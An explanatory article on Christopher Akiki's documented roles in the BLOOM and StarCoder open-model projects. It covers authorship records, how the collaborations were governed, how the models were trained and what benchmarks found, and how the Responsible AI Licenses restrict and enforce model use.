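# Christopher Akiki's contributions to the BLOOM and StarCoder open model releases

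## Akiki's part in the two projects, from authorship records and participants' accounts

Christopher Akiki, a researcher in language processing and information retrieval (the study of how search engines find and rank documents), took part in two large public efforts to build language models. One produced BLOOM, a 2022 model that writes in dozens of human languages, and the other produced StarCoder, a 2023 model that writes computer code. Both teams let anyone download their models, under licences that forbid certain harmful uses. The papers list Akiki's affiliations as Leipzig University and ScaDS.AI, a German research centre for data analytics and artificial intelligence.

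A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens as the product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before the $t$-th. To generate text, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and StarCoder has 15.5 billion. BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, a 1.61-terabyte text collection in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. StarCoder was trained on data from The Stack, a public collection of source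 code whose licences allow broad reuse.

Some companies offer their models only as an online service, where users send text and get text back. If the developers publish the parameters instead, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, study how it works inside, or train it further. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal et al., 2023) calls such models "open-access"; another common name is open-weight. The term covers only the parameters, and several developers have published those without releasing the training data.

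### The two collaborations

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets online, discussed with two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, what researchers could do with the Jean Zay supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience*, a case study of the project, that the talks soon settled on training a model of about 100 billion parameters, because private labs were training most models of that size with no outside oversight. The project held its launch event in May 2021 and its closing workshop in May 2022, and released BLOOM that July.

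BigCode, which built StarCoder, copied the idea but had a firmer structure. Harm de Vries, of the research arm of the business software company ServiceNow, proposed it to Wolf in Utrecht, and ServiceNow and Hugging Face signed a research agreement. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a steering committee, led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, that managed the project and broke ties as a last resort. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit. By May 2023 there were 675 participants. Staff of the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and the card estimates that volunteers gave at least as much time again.

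### The authorship record

BLOOM has hundreds of authors, and Le Scao and colleagues sort them into ten categories by the work they did. Akiki is in five: Major Contributors, Dataset, Broader Impacts, Applications and Organization. The paper's sixth section defines these categories more loosely than their names suggest.

Akiki is one of 35 people listed as major contributors to BLOOM. A major contributor is someone "without whom BLOOM would not have happened", someone who spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience, or both. Either condition is demanding, so the listing puts Akiki in a small core group, but it doesn't show which condition Akiki met. Akiki's third place in the list has no significance, because the team deliberately put Teven Le Scao first and ordered everyone else at random.

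The other four categories mix people who did a kind of work with people who co-wrote a particular paper or document. Organization covers those who coordinated BigScience and also everyone who wrote the case study about it. Seven of the eleven people in that category, including Akiki, wrote the case study, so he would be listed there with or without any coordinating work. Applications includes the people who wrote a paper on historical texts, on which Akiki was second author. Dataset includes everyone who wrote the ROOTS paper, Akiki among them.

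Akiki's listing under Broader Impacts is the easiest to read too much into. The category has about a hundred names, including people who wrote the project's ethical charter, licence or model card (a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits) and people who studied privacy, social effects or BLOOM's carbon footprint. Akiki may be listed for any of this work, so the listing is no evidence that Akiki wrote the BLOOM licence.

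For BigCode, the best evidence concerns a smaller model that came before StarCoder. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, close with a list of who did what under eight headings, and Akiki is under five of them: model licence, redaction of personal information, dataset, tokenizer and opt-out. These are narrower headings than BLOOM's, and they tie Akiki to specific pieces of work:

- The tokenizer cuts source code into tokens. Akiki is the first of six names here, though the authors give no rule for the order. The group trained the tokenizer on about 2.6 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript and kept the design conservative because this was the community's first model.
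- The opt-out process let programmers ask for the removal of their code from The Stack. Akiki is one of eight names. Nine people asked before the deadline of 31 October 2022, and the team removed 138 of their repositories (project folders on the code-hosting site GitHub).
- The redaction group, fifteen people, wrote filters to find and replace email addresses, internet addresses and secret keys. On a test set of 400 files the filters found over 90% of the email addresses but only slightly more than half of the keys.
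- Ten people share the credit for the licence. It is fair to say that Akiki helped with it, and nobody has set down what each of the ten did.

Hughes and colleagues report that SantaCoder was released under version 0.1 of BigCode's licence and StarCoder under version 1.0. The ten names in the licence credit belong to the earlier release, so the credit does not automatically carry over to StarCoder.

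Akiki is eighth of 67 authors on the StarCoder paper. The SantaCoder paper lists individual contributions between its conclusion and references, but the StarCoder paper has only acknowledgements there. The Governance Card names the steering committee's two leaders and the core team, neither of which includes Akiki, and refers readers to the papers for individual contributions. Without a stated rule for author order, even a seemingly early place is weak evidence of how much Akiki did and no evidence of what the work was. The only hint is that the StarCoder paper cites Akiki's research on search engines for datasets when it introduces the tools for checking whether StarCoder's output copies its training data.

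Akiki does not appear in either the BLOOM or the SantaCoder list under model architecture, the engineering or running of the training, or evaluation. Akiki's credits are for the data, the rules and organisation around the models, and one tokenizer.

None of this gives Akiki's own opinion of open release. Akiki's web page, *publications*, has 25 entries from 2020 to 2024, one of them a duplicate, and all have co-authors. The subjects include musical sentiment, darknet forums, argument search and university teaching. A publication list leaves out talks and posts, so Akiki may well have given a personal view in one of those. The views on openness in the papers are joint ones, so it would be a mistake to attribute any one sentence to Akiki alone.

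### The BigScience case study

The case study is the closest thing to Akiki's own account of BigScience. Akiki is the first of its seven authors, and three of the others worked at Hugging Face, so it is an assessment of the project by its own organisers.

Akiki and colleagues criticize an approach they call "train first, ask questions later", in which a lab collects whatever text is easy to get from the web, trains the largest model it can, and deals with ethics afterwards as damage control. They blame this partly on convenience, because web text is plentiful and labs use it whether or not it suits the purpose. But people with poor internet access contribute little of that text, and a model trained on it may reinforce the inequalities it contains. BigScience was meant to have a wider range of people raise these questions while the model was still being built.

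The organisers began with ten working groups and ended with 30, each with its own chairs. Some dealt with the model and the supercomputer, others with data sources, evaluation, law or ethics. Participants could join several groups and start new ones, and a few groups, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, became separate projects. Groups were supposed to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead. Most discussion was in writing, to suit people in different time zones, but the organisers found they still needed live meetings for anything subtle.

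The ethical charter set out values for the whole project. Its drafters started from value pluralism, the view that people may rank moral values differently without any of the values counting for less. They also distinguished intrinsic values, which matter in themselves and should last, from extrinsic values, which serve the intrinsic ones and may change. For example, they treated inclusivity as intrinsic and interdisciplinarity as a means to it. Drafting alternated between live meetings every two weeks and written comments, and engagement picked up only after a first draft existed. Participants adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debate, so more people probably approved the charter than shaped it. The authors concede that the questionnaire left less room for nuance.

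BigScience only partly avoided the habit it criticised. Ideally, a team would settle how to govern data before choosing sources, and choose sources before preparing and analysing the text. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel, with "more or less success depending on the ...", in the authors' words. They therefore raised some of the questions before training, but not always before making the decisions those questions were meant to inform.

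Akiki and colleagues also discuss money and control in BigScience, which never became a legal entity. This let people from industry join as individuals without lengthy approval from their employers. It also meant that the project could not pay contributors or cover licensing fees, and that companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. When consensus was slow and a deadline was close, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full time. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without this help. Because BLOOM's volunteers had the support of a company and the use of a state supercomputer, the project is poor evidence that volunteers can build a large model without a company behind them.

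Over 1,200 people registered and got access to the project's channels. Of these, 365, under a third, made a direct contribution to the released work that could be traced. Some useful work, such as advice in a meeting, leaves no trace, so the true figure is probably higher, but 365 is still a better guide to the size of the workforce than 1,200.

At the end, the organisers sent round a survey, and 24 people answered. They rated the project highly overall, along with communication inside their own groups. Almost 70% (about 16 people) said they would join a follow-up, and nobody ruled it out. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of all participants, the true share willing to join could plausibly lie anywhere between about 47% and 82%. Because respondents chose to reply, and people who had drifted away or left annoyed were presumably the least likely to do so, the survey cannot show that most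 participants were satisfied.

These responses are better evidence for the complaints, because a few people's reports can be enough to show that a problem existed, and these respondents were mostly well disposed. They rated communication between groups much lower than communication within them. They also criticised the dominance of English in a project with multilingual aims. People who joined late struggled to find their way around the many channels and groups. When asked what to change, most respondents wanted more steering, an earlier start or more funding.

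### Two interview studies

Akiki was also second author of *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023), a short comparison of three volunteer communities: BigScience; The Turing Way, whose volunteers write a handbook of good practice in data science; and a Mozilla Festival working group on trustworthy AI. Ding, Akiki and colleagues interviewed community leaders and mapped how members discover a community, join it, contribute and come to lead. In all three, the reputation of the host organisation and of prominent members helped attract people. Anyone interested could join through a chat channel, a mailing list or a video call. Many newcomers only read and listened at first, which the leaders considered normal. In BigScience, openings for new contributors depended on the stage of the work because the working groups had hard deadlines. Any member could propose a project and recruit others to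 it, but Hugging Face formally hired people for some leadership roles.

Ding and colleagues conclude that such communities fill "an important gap" by lowering the barriers to work on AI, but their method is not strong enough to establish this. The researchers came from the communities or their host organisations, did not say how many interviews they held, and asked leaders to describe members' experience. The BigScience survey was small but collected answers directly from members. It supports Ding and colleagues' own caution that a low barrier to entry is not enough to make people take part actively. Anyone interested could join the chat channels, but some who arrived late had trouble getting oriented there.

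*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, allows a partial check. It draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects, including one developer from BigScience, but does not cover BigCode. It is not fully independent of the earlier work, since Jennifer Ding co-wrote both interview studies and another of its authors works at Hugging Face.

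The paper supports the case study on two points. The BigScience interviewee called broad inclusion the project's guiding value and described spending significant resources on recruiting beyond the organisers' personal networks. The paper also reports that access to computing power determines who can train a large model, and gives BLOOM's use of Jean Zay as an example of a way around the problem. Across the 14 projects, it found that outsiders took part much more after a model's release than during its training, when the work needs rare expertise and many companies guard their methods. BigScience was unusual in bringing so many people in early.

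Linåker and colleagues are less convincing on how large BigScience was and who controlled it. In their review of earlier research, they credit it with over 1,000 contributors, which is much closer to the number who registered than to the 365 whose work the organisers could trace. Ding and colleagues, including Akiki, had also described over 1,000 volunteers working together. Linåker and colleagues cite BigScience as a case of informal, decentralised governance, but note elsewhere that Hugging Face coordinated it. The case study is consistent with a mixture of the two, in which working groups ran their own affairs and Hugging Face stepped in when time ran out.

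The researchers first selected projects for their sample by downloads and reuse on Hugging Face, and noticed that community-driven projects were missing. They then added BigScience and several others from their own knowledge of the field. By 2025, projects of this kind were well known to researchers, but their models were not among those people downloaded and adapted most.

BigCode has had less scrutiny of this sort. Neither interview study covers it, and the fullest description of how it was run is the Governance Card. Eight of the card's nine authors worked for Hugging Face or ServiceNow.

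## How BLOOM and StarCoder were built and what tests found

BLOOM and StarCoder are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, 70 in BLOOM and 40 in StarCoder. Every layer has an attention step, which updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens. In "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", attention can link "were" to "dogs" even though "cat" is nearer. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the next-token probabilities.

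### The languages in BLOOM

BLOOM's builders started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they added other Niger-Congo languages of Africa alongside Swahili, and other Indic languages of South Asia alongside Hindi and Urdu. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. Le Scao and colleagues wanted fluent speakers involved because web collections often rely on software to sort pages by language, with nobody fluent checking the result.

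ROOTS combines 498 datasets. Volunteers identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. These sources could not supply enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so the team took 38% of the corpus from OSCAR, a collection drawn from a general web crawl. In their case study, the organisers criticise labs for relying on whatever web text is easy to get, but BigScience ended up doing the same for this part of its data. It took more care than usual over filtering. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language, and the filters targeted spam and machine-made pages rather than particular subjects.

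The 46 languages contributed very unequal amounts of text. English makes up about 485 GB of the 1.61 TB, or 30%. The Niger-Congo family accounts for 21 of the languages but only about 0.4 GB of text, roughly 0.025%, and more than half of that is Swahili. The Chitumbuka portion is 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella. The total of 46 counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

The translation tests show a similar gap. Le Scao and colleagues gave BLOOM one example translation and a new sentence to translate, then scored its output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. BLOOM scored 45.0 for English to French and 2.6 for English to Yoruba. ROOTS has 208 GB of French and 0.09 GB of Yoruba.

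The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though. Swahili has less than three times as much text as Yoruba, yet BLOOM scored 20.5 translating into Swahili. M2M-100, a much smaller model built only for translation, scored just 2.2 into Yoruba, so the difficulty was not unique to BLOOM. BLOOM also translated well from Galician, which isn't in ROOTS but closely resembles Portuguese. Le Scao and colleagues attribute the very poor results between Swahili and Yoruba to scarce data, saying each language had under 50,000 tokens. That figure must be a mistake, because their own table lists about 236 million bytes of Swahili and 90 million of Yoruba.

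The team also checked whether the tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, split text in some languages into too many tokens. The goal was to produce at most about 10% more tokens than a tokenizer made for that language alone. The tokenizer met this goal for English, French, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi but not for Arabic. The published check includes no Niger-Congo language.

### Training BLOOM

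Training took about three and a half months on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM's parameters alone occupy about 350 GB at two bytes each, while each of the machine's graphics processors (GPUs) had 80 GB of memory. The engineers therefore spread each copy of the network over many GPUs, by splitting individual layers and placing different layers on different GPUs. They ran several copies at once on different text, using 384 GPUs in all. One or two GPUs failed in an average week, but spare machines took over automatically and the system saved its progress every three hours, so the failures caused little delay.

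ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, and the team originally planned to train BLOOM on it in a single pass. During training, new research revised the estimates of how much data a large model needs, and the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion.

The team also added a step to BLOOM that it may not have needed, which rescaled the numbers entering the first layer. A trial model with 104 billion parameters had been unstable in training, and this step helped. Smaller experiments showed that it made a model worse at tasks for which the model had no examples, but the team kept it because a failed run would have been a much greater loss. Researchers later attributed much of the instability to the trial's number format, and BLOOM's final run used a different one. Le Scao and colleagues concede that the new format may have been enough by itself.

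Training BLOOM emitted an estimated 81 tons of CO2 equivalent. Of this, 25 tons came from the energy used for the training computation, 11 from manufacturing the equipment, and 45 from the idle consumption of the equipment and computing cluster. Most published figures for other models cover only the training energy, so they should be compared with the 25 tons. On that measure, BLOOM emitted about a third as much as OPT, a model of similar size from Meta, despite using more electricity (433 megawatt-hours against 324). BLOOM's emissions were lower because it was trained in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. Neither the 81 tons nor the 25 includes trial runs and evaluations. The final training run caused about 37% of the emissions from all of BigScience's computing.

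### What tests found about BLOOM

All the scores below are historical. Open-weight models available in late 2026 are far more capable than any model described here.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, BLOOM had a pass@1 of 15.5%. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, judged by running the code against tests. GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, scored 15.4%. About 11% of ROOTS is code, a similar share to GPT-NeoX's training data. OpenAI's Codex is many times smaller than BLOOM, with 12 billion parameters, but it had extra training on code and scored 28.8%.

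For English comprehension, the team used seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard benchmark. They wrote the prompts without first trying them on any model and tested each model on five prompts per task, to approximate what a new user would get. BLOOM generally scored below OPT when the prompt contained no worked example, but matched or beat it when given one. Le Scao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on many languages had not harmed BLOOM's English. The evidence for that is thin, because both models averaged close to random guessing on most of the tasks, and models that are guessing tend to get similar scores.

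HELM, a broader benchmark, gave each model five examples per question, again only in English. BLOOM was about as accurate as the first version of GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT and several newer models. Its confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right. It did better in other languages, writing better summaries than OPT.

Many of BLOOM's weak results come from its training, which taught it to continue text and not to follow instructions. BigScience later trained it further on tasks written as prompts, such as questions and translations, and released the result as BLOOMZ. BLOOM had scored near chance on several multilingual reasoning tests with no examples in the prompt, and BLOOMZ did much better. The extra training did not improve results on HumanEval, where BLOOMZ scored 12.1%.

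The bias test used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The team prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence in each of 1,677 pairs. A score of 50% means no overall preference for stereotypes. BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French, which Le Scao and colleagues write "suggests an overall absence of bias".

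A score near 50% does not show that BLOOM is unbiased. Random choices would also average 50%, and since BLOOM was near chance on much of SuperGLUE, it may just have been bad at following the instruction to choose. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In English the scores ranged from 48.2% for physical appearance to 53.8% for religion, and each of these is itself an average over many pairs. The test's creators designed it for a different type of language model, and adapting it meant that earlier checks of its validity no longer fully applied. It also covered only two of the 46 languages. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems and recommend comparing the results with other measures. On HELM, BLOOM was average for bias and slightly more toxic than average in English.

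### Building StarCoder

StarCoder was smaller than BLOOM and built for code. Li and colleagues selected 86 programming languages from The Stack, mainly by popularity and amount of code. Eighteen volunteers checked that samples of 300 file types contained normal code written by people, and the team dropped 36 of the types. About a fifth of the training tokens were ordinary language, from sources such as documentation and discussions of bugs.

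The team trained StarCoder in two stages. The first produced StarCoderBase, which has less than a tenth of BLOOM's parameters but was trained on 1 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as BLOOM. The team then trained StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder. The first stage took 320,256 GPU-hours, or about 26 days on 512 GPUs. Li and colleagues estimated the emissions from this stage at about 17 tonnes, counting only electricity.

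StarCoder can use about 8,000 tokens of context at once, compared with about 2,000 for BLOOM. The longer context matters for code because a function may depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on new code in ten programming languages, and in all ten it predicted the next token better with 8,000 tokens of context than with 2,000.

A model that only continues text is awkward for editing, because a programmer often wants to insert something in the middle of a file. Suppose the gap in this function needs filling:

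```python
def average(numbers):
    total = ____
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The line after the gap shows that `total` should be the sum of the numbers, so the answer is `sum(numbers)`. A model that reads only from left to right would have to guess without that line. The team therefore split about half of the code files used in training into a beginning, middle and end, and put the middle last, with markers to show what had moved. Through ordinary next-token prediction, the model then learned to write the middle from the text on both sides. When Li and colleagues removed single lines from Python solutions, StarCoder restored 62% of them exactly, compared with 44% for SantaCoder, the project's earlier and much smaller model.

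StarCoder also uses multi-query attention, which makes it cheaper to run for many users at once. In attention, each token has a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of them lists of numbers. The output for token $t$ is a weighted average of the values of the tokens up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

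Here $d$ is the length of each query. The better a token's key matches the current query, the more weight its value gets. StarCoder runs 48 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

In ordinary attention, every head has its own keys and values. The program stores them for the whole text and reads them back from memory each time it produces a token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With multi-query attention, StarCoder's 48 heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, so the program stores and reads only a forty-eighth as much. Given StarCoder's published dimensions and two bytes per number, the keys and values for a full-length text would take about 8 GB with ordinary attention and about 0.17 GB with multi-query attention. An 80 GB GPU has about 49 GB left after loading the parameters. Ignoring other uses of memory, it could hold six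 full-length texts at once with ordinary attention and nearly 300 with multi-query attention.

### How StarCoder compared with other models

The main comparison was with code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that first powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Before training, the team had removed files that contained the test problems or their solutions. Li and colleagues report these pass@1 scores on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems:

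| Model | Parameters | Open-weight | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | yes | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | yes | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16 billion | yes | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | yes | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| code-cushman-001 | 12 billion | no | 33.5% | 45.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 175 billion | no | 45.9% | 60.3% |

StarCoder was the best of the open-weight models tested, but a larger OpenAI model was well ahead of it. Li and colleagues say that StarCoder outperformed code-cushman-001. The MBPP results support this, but on HumanEval the two models were level, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points, or less than one of the test's 164 problems.

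Small changes to a test can have a larger effect. In a second comparison, the team used a version of HumanEval translated into 18 other programming languages. To make translation possible, its creators had reformatted some of the Python problems and dropped three. On the Python part of this version, StarCoder again scored 33.6%, but code-cushman-001 fell from 33.5% to 30.7%. StarCoder's lead grew from 0.1 to 2.9 points, although neither model had changed.

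StarCoderBase beat the other open-weight models in all 19 languages and was roughly level with code-cushman-001 in most of them. The extra Python training left StarCoder's performance intact in most other languages, but lowered its score from StarCoderBase's 17.3% to 1.2% in Ruby and from 11.8% to almost zero in Racket. These drops are missing from the paper's summary, which describes StarCoder as keeping its performance in other languages.

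HumanEval problems are short puzzles, so Li and colleagues also tested the models on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 realistic data science tasks. StarCoder solved 26.0% of them, compared with 18.1% for code-cushman-001 and 11.7% for CodeGen-Mono. StarCoder led CodeGen-Mono by about 14 points on DS-1000 but only about four on HumanEval, which makes HumanEval a poor guide to practical work.

In a security test, StarCoderBase and code-cushman-001 wrote code for 40 situations where a particular flaw is easy to introduce. The flaw appeared in 39.8% of StarCoderBase's valid programs and 42.3% of code-cushman-001's, so code from either model needed review before it was safe to use.

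The team tested StarCoderBase for social bias with StereoSet, in which each item offers a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word and an irrelevant one. For "our housekeeper is ___", the choices include "Mexican", "Italian" and "computer". A model choosing at random would often pick the irrelevant word, so StereoSet, unlike BLOOM's test, can distinguish a lack of preference from a lack of understanding. StarCoderBase preferred a meaningful word 86% of the time and the stereotype over the anti-stereotype 55.5% of the time, where 50% is ideal. It was less biased on this test than the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which preferred the stereotype 63.4% of the time.

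In a toxicity test, the team collected responses to 10,000 prompts that often lead models to produce offensive text. An automatic classifier flagged 0.42% of the responses from StarCoderBase, 0.74% of those from LLaMA and 0.21% of those from CodeGen-Multi, another code model. These tests were in English only.

### StarCoder2

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Akiki also co-wrote, introduced a second generation of StarCoder, with models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The training set was four times larger than the first generation's and included both permissively licensed code and code for which the team had found no licence. The largest model trained on about 4.3 trillion tokens in total, going over the same data between four and five times. The context length doubled to about 16,000 tokens. The team also replaced multi-query attention with a compromise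 in which each group of heads shares its own keys and values. They gave the largest model only four sets of keys and values for its 48 heads so that the change wouldn't slow it down much.

On HumanEval, the largest StarCoder2 scored 46.3% and StarCoderBase 29.3%. The models always picked the most probable token in these tests, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. When Lozhkov and colleagues used a stricter version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, the scores fell to 37.8% and 25.6%, because the original tests had passed some faulty programs. The smallest StarCoder2 roughly matched StarCoderBase with a fifth as many parameters.

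The largest model did worse than StarCoderBase on two tests. Because of a programming error, it got too little practice at filling gaps for most of its training, and it restored only 48% of missing Python lines, compared with 62% for StarCoderBase. In the security test, 39.2% of its valid programs had the flaw, compared with 35.6% for StarCoderBase in the same round of testing. Lozhkov and colleagues suggest that programs that work properly are more likely to expose a vulnerability. In their tests, all the code models they compared produced roughly the same amount of harmful text.

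StarCoder2 was not the strongest open-weight code model even when it came out. In the rival DeepSeekCoder family, the 33-billion-parameter model scored 54.3% on HumanEval. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 47.6%, slightly more than the largest StarCoder2 model, which has more than twice as many parameters.

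## What the Responsible AI Licenses forbid and how they have worked

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) lets people use a model or program on condition that they avoid a list of harmful uses. The RAIL Initiative has promoted such licences since 2019, and several of its members made the case for them in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022). Developers at the time seemed to have to choose between publishing a model and losing control of it, or holding it back, as OpenAI first did with the full GPT-2. Companies and institutes had written dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. A licence is a contract, so the licensor can sue over a breach.

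Contractor and colleagues showed how to turn a system's known limits into legal terms. One weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and forecast badly elsewhere, so their sample clause forbade using it for any other region. They also drafted a sample licence with harsh penalties for a breach. The owner could end the licence, demand the return or destruction of every copy, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year.

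They expected licences to work partly without lawsuits, because corporate lawyers check software terms before engineers use the software and would rather avoid the risk. But they warned that an independent developer would struggle to sue a large corporation, and that unenforced licences could become "ethics washing", a show of ethics with little substance. They suggested that volunteers publish lists of violations and offer free legal help.

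### Names and versions

Under the RAIL Initiative's naming rules, a RAIL must restrict how people use the work and require anyone who passes it on to keep those restrictions. "Open" means the work is free of charge and others may share it, changed or unchanged, under their own terms if they keep the restrictions. A final letter shows what the restrictions apply to, such as M for a model or S for source code, so an OpenRAIL-M is an open licence that restricts the use of a model.

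BLOOM uses the BigScience RAIL License v1.0, dated 19 May 2022. BigScience then adapted that licence for other models as the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which the RAIL Initiative describes as almost the same. SantaCoder uses BigCode's CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License (2022), and StarCoder uses the BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1.0.

### What the two licences forbid

The public database ScanCode LicenseDB holds the full texts of the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, which covers BLOOM, and the *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, which covers StarCoder. Both projects license their source code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source licence, and the use restrictions apply only to the models.

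BLOOM's licence has 13 restrictions. They draw on the project's ethical charter, BLOOM's model card and, according to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. Le Scao and colleagues wanted the licence to cover every likely way of using the model, including prompting, fine-tuning (further training) and the use of its output probabilities. It also covers distillation, so a developer who trains a new model on BLOOM's output to make it perform like BLOOM has to keep the restrictions, even without copying any of BLOOM's parameters.

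StarCoder's licence has 14 restrictions. The new one forbids using the model "to generate and/or disseminate malware". Li and colleagues explain that a scan had found 654 unsafe files in The Stack. The team removed them, but others may have escaped detection, and StarCoder might be able to write malware. Many of the other restrictions are narrower than BLOOM's:

| Subject | BLOOM's licence forbids | StarCoder's licence forbids |
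|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | uses that intend it or have that effect | uses that intend it |
| Defamation and harassment | all | only if intentional |
| Impersonation | all | only to deceive |
| Medical advice | all | only as a substitute for a professional's |
| Courts, policing, immigration and asylum | generating information for use in these areas | fully automated decisions in these areas |
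| Machine-written text without a label | in any context | in any public context |

A hiring tool built on BLOOM that unintentionally put women at a disadvantage would breach the licence's discrimination clauses. The same tool built on StarCoder probably would not, although it could still breach the general ban on illegal uses. Intent is also harder to prove than effect. BigCode's FAQ mentions the malware clause among the main changes from BigScience's licence, but not the narrowing of the other clauses.

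Li and colleagues call StarCoder's licence "more commercially viable", and several other changes fit that description. It drops BLOOM's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, a rule that would be awkward for a company with a finished product. It also lets a company put the restrictions into its own words if the new wording serves the same purpose. StarCoder's licence is stricter about documentation. Anyone who shares the model must pass on its documentation, and anyone who shares a modified version must document the changes to at least the same standard.

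BigCode credits thirteen people, including Akiki, with writing StarCoder's licence, but does not say who wrote which parts. Akiki therefore worked on licensing for StarCoder as well as SantaCoder.

### An example: malware from a StarCoder app

A company could fine-tune StarCoder and sell online access to it as a coding assistant, and a customer could use the assistant to write ransomware. BigCode discusses the company's position in a similar case.

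The company had to accept the licence before downloading StarCoder, so it has a contract with the licensor (whoever holds the rights to the model or acts for the holders). Its fine-tuned version counts as a modification of StarCoder. Selling online access counts as sharing the model, even though customers never receive the parameters. The company may charge whatever it likes, but it must:

- forbid its customers the same uses, in BigCode's words or its own
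- give them a copy of StarCoder's licence
- keep StarCoder's documentation and copyright notices, and document its own changes
- make clear to them that a model writes the code

The customer has therefore broken the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account, which is the quickest remedy anyone has. The licence does not require the company to look for misuse, so it has probably met its obligations if it passed on the restrictions. If it left them out, the company has itself breached the licence.

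The licensor has fewer options. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigCode acknowledges that the model contains no mechanism for this. Only the model's host, here the company, can cut off a user. If the customer had downloaded StarCoder and run it at home, nobody could have done so.

The licensor would also find it difficult to sue the customer. The licence applies to anyone who uses the model, but this customer agreed only to the company's terms, so a court might find no contract with the licensor. The licence also has none of the penalties for misuse in Contractor and colleagues' sample, and its only termination clause concerns people who sue over patents. The licensor would have to rely on general contract law, which usually compensates a party for its losses, and a project that gives its model away would find it hard to show any. The ransomware's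 victims are not parties to the licence and would have to rely on other laws.

Copyright might give the licensor a stronger claim. Permission to copy the model depends on obeying the restrictions, so someone who breaks them may be copying it unlawfully. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, agree that copyright law can usually enforce such conditions, but they doubt that it protects a model's parameters. Parameters may have no human author and may be purely functional, and either would rule out copyright. The licensor would then have only the contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. StarCoder's licence allows for this possibility by stating that it is a contract as well as a copyright licence, and that its other terms stay in force if a court strikes one out.

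BLOOM's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, but BigScience never became a legal entity, so it is not obvious which of its hundreds of participants could bring a case or who would pay for it.

Restrictions of this kind had not been "tested in court" by May 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

### How many models have such licences

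The same research group had already published a survey, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). Both papers argue for RAILs, and Danish Contractor, who co-wrote StarCoder's licence, is an author of each.

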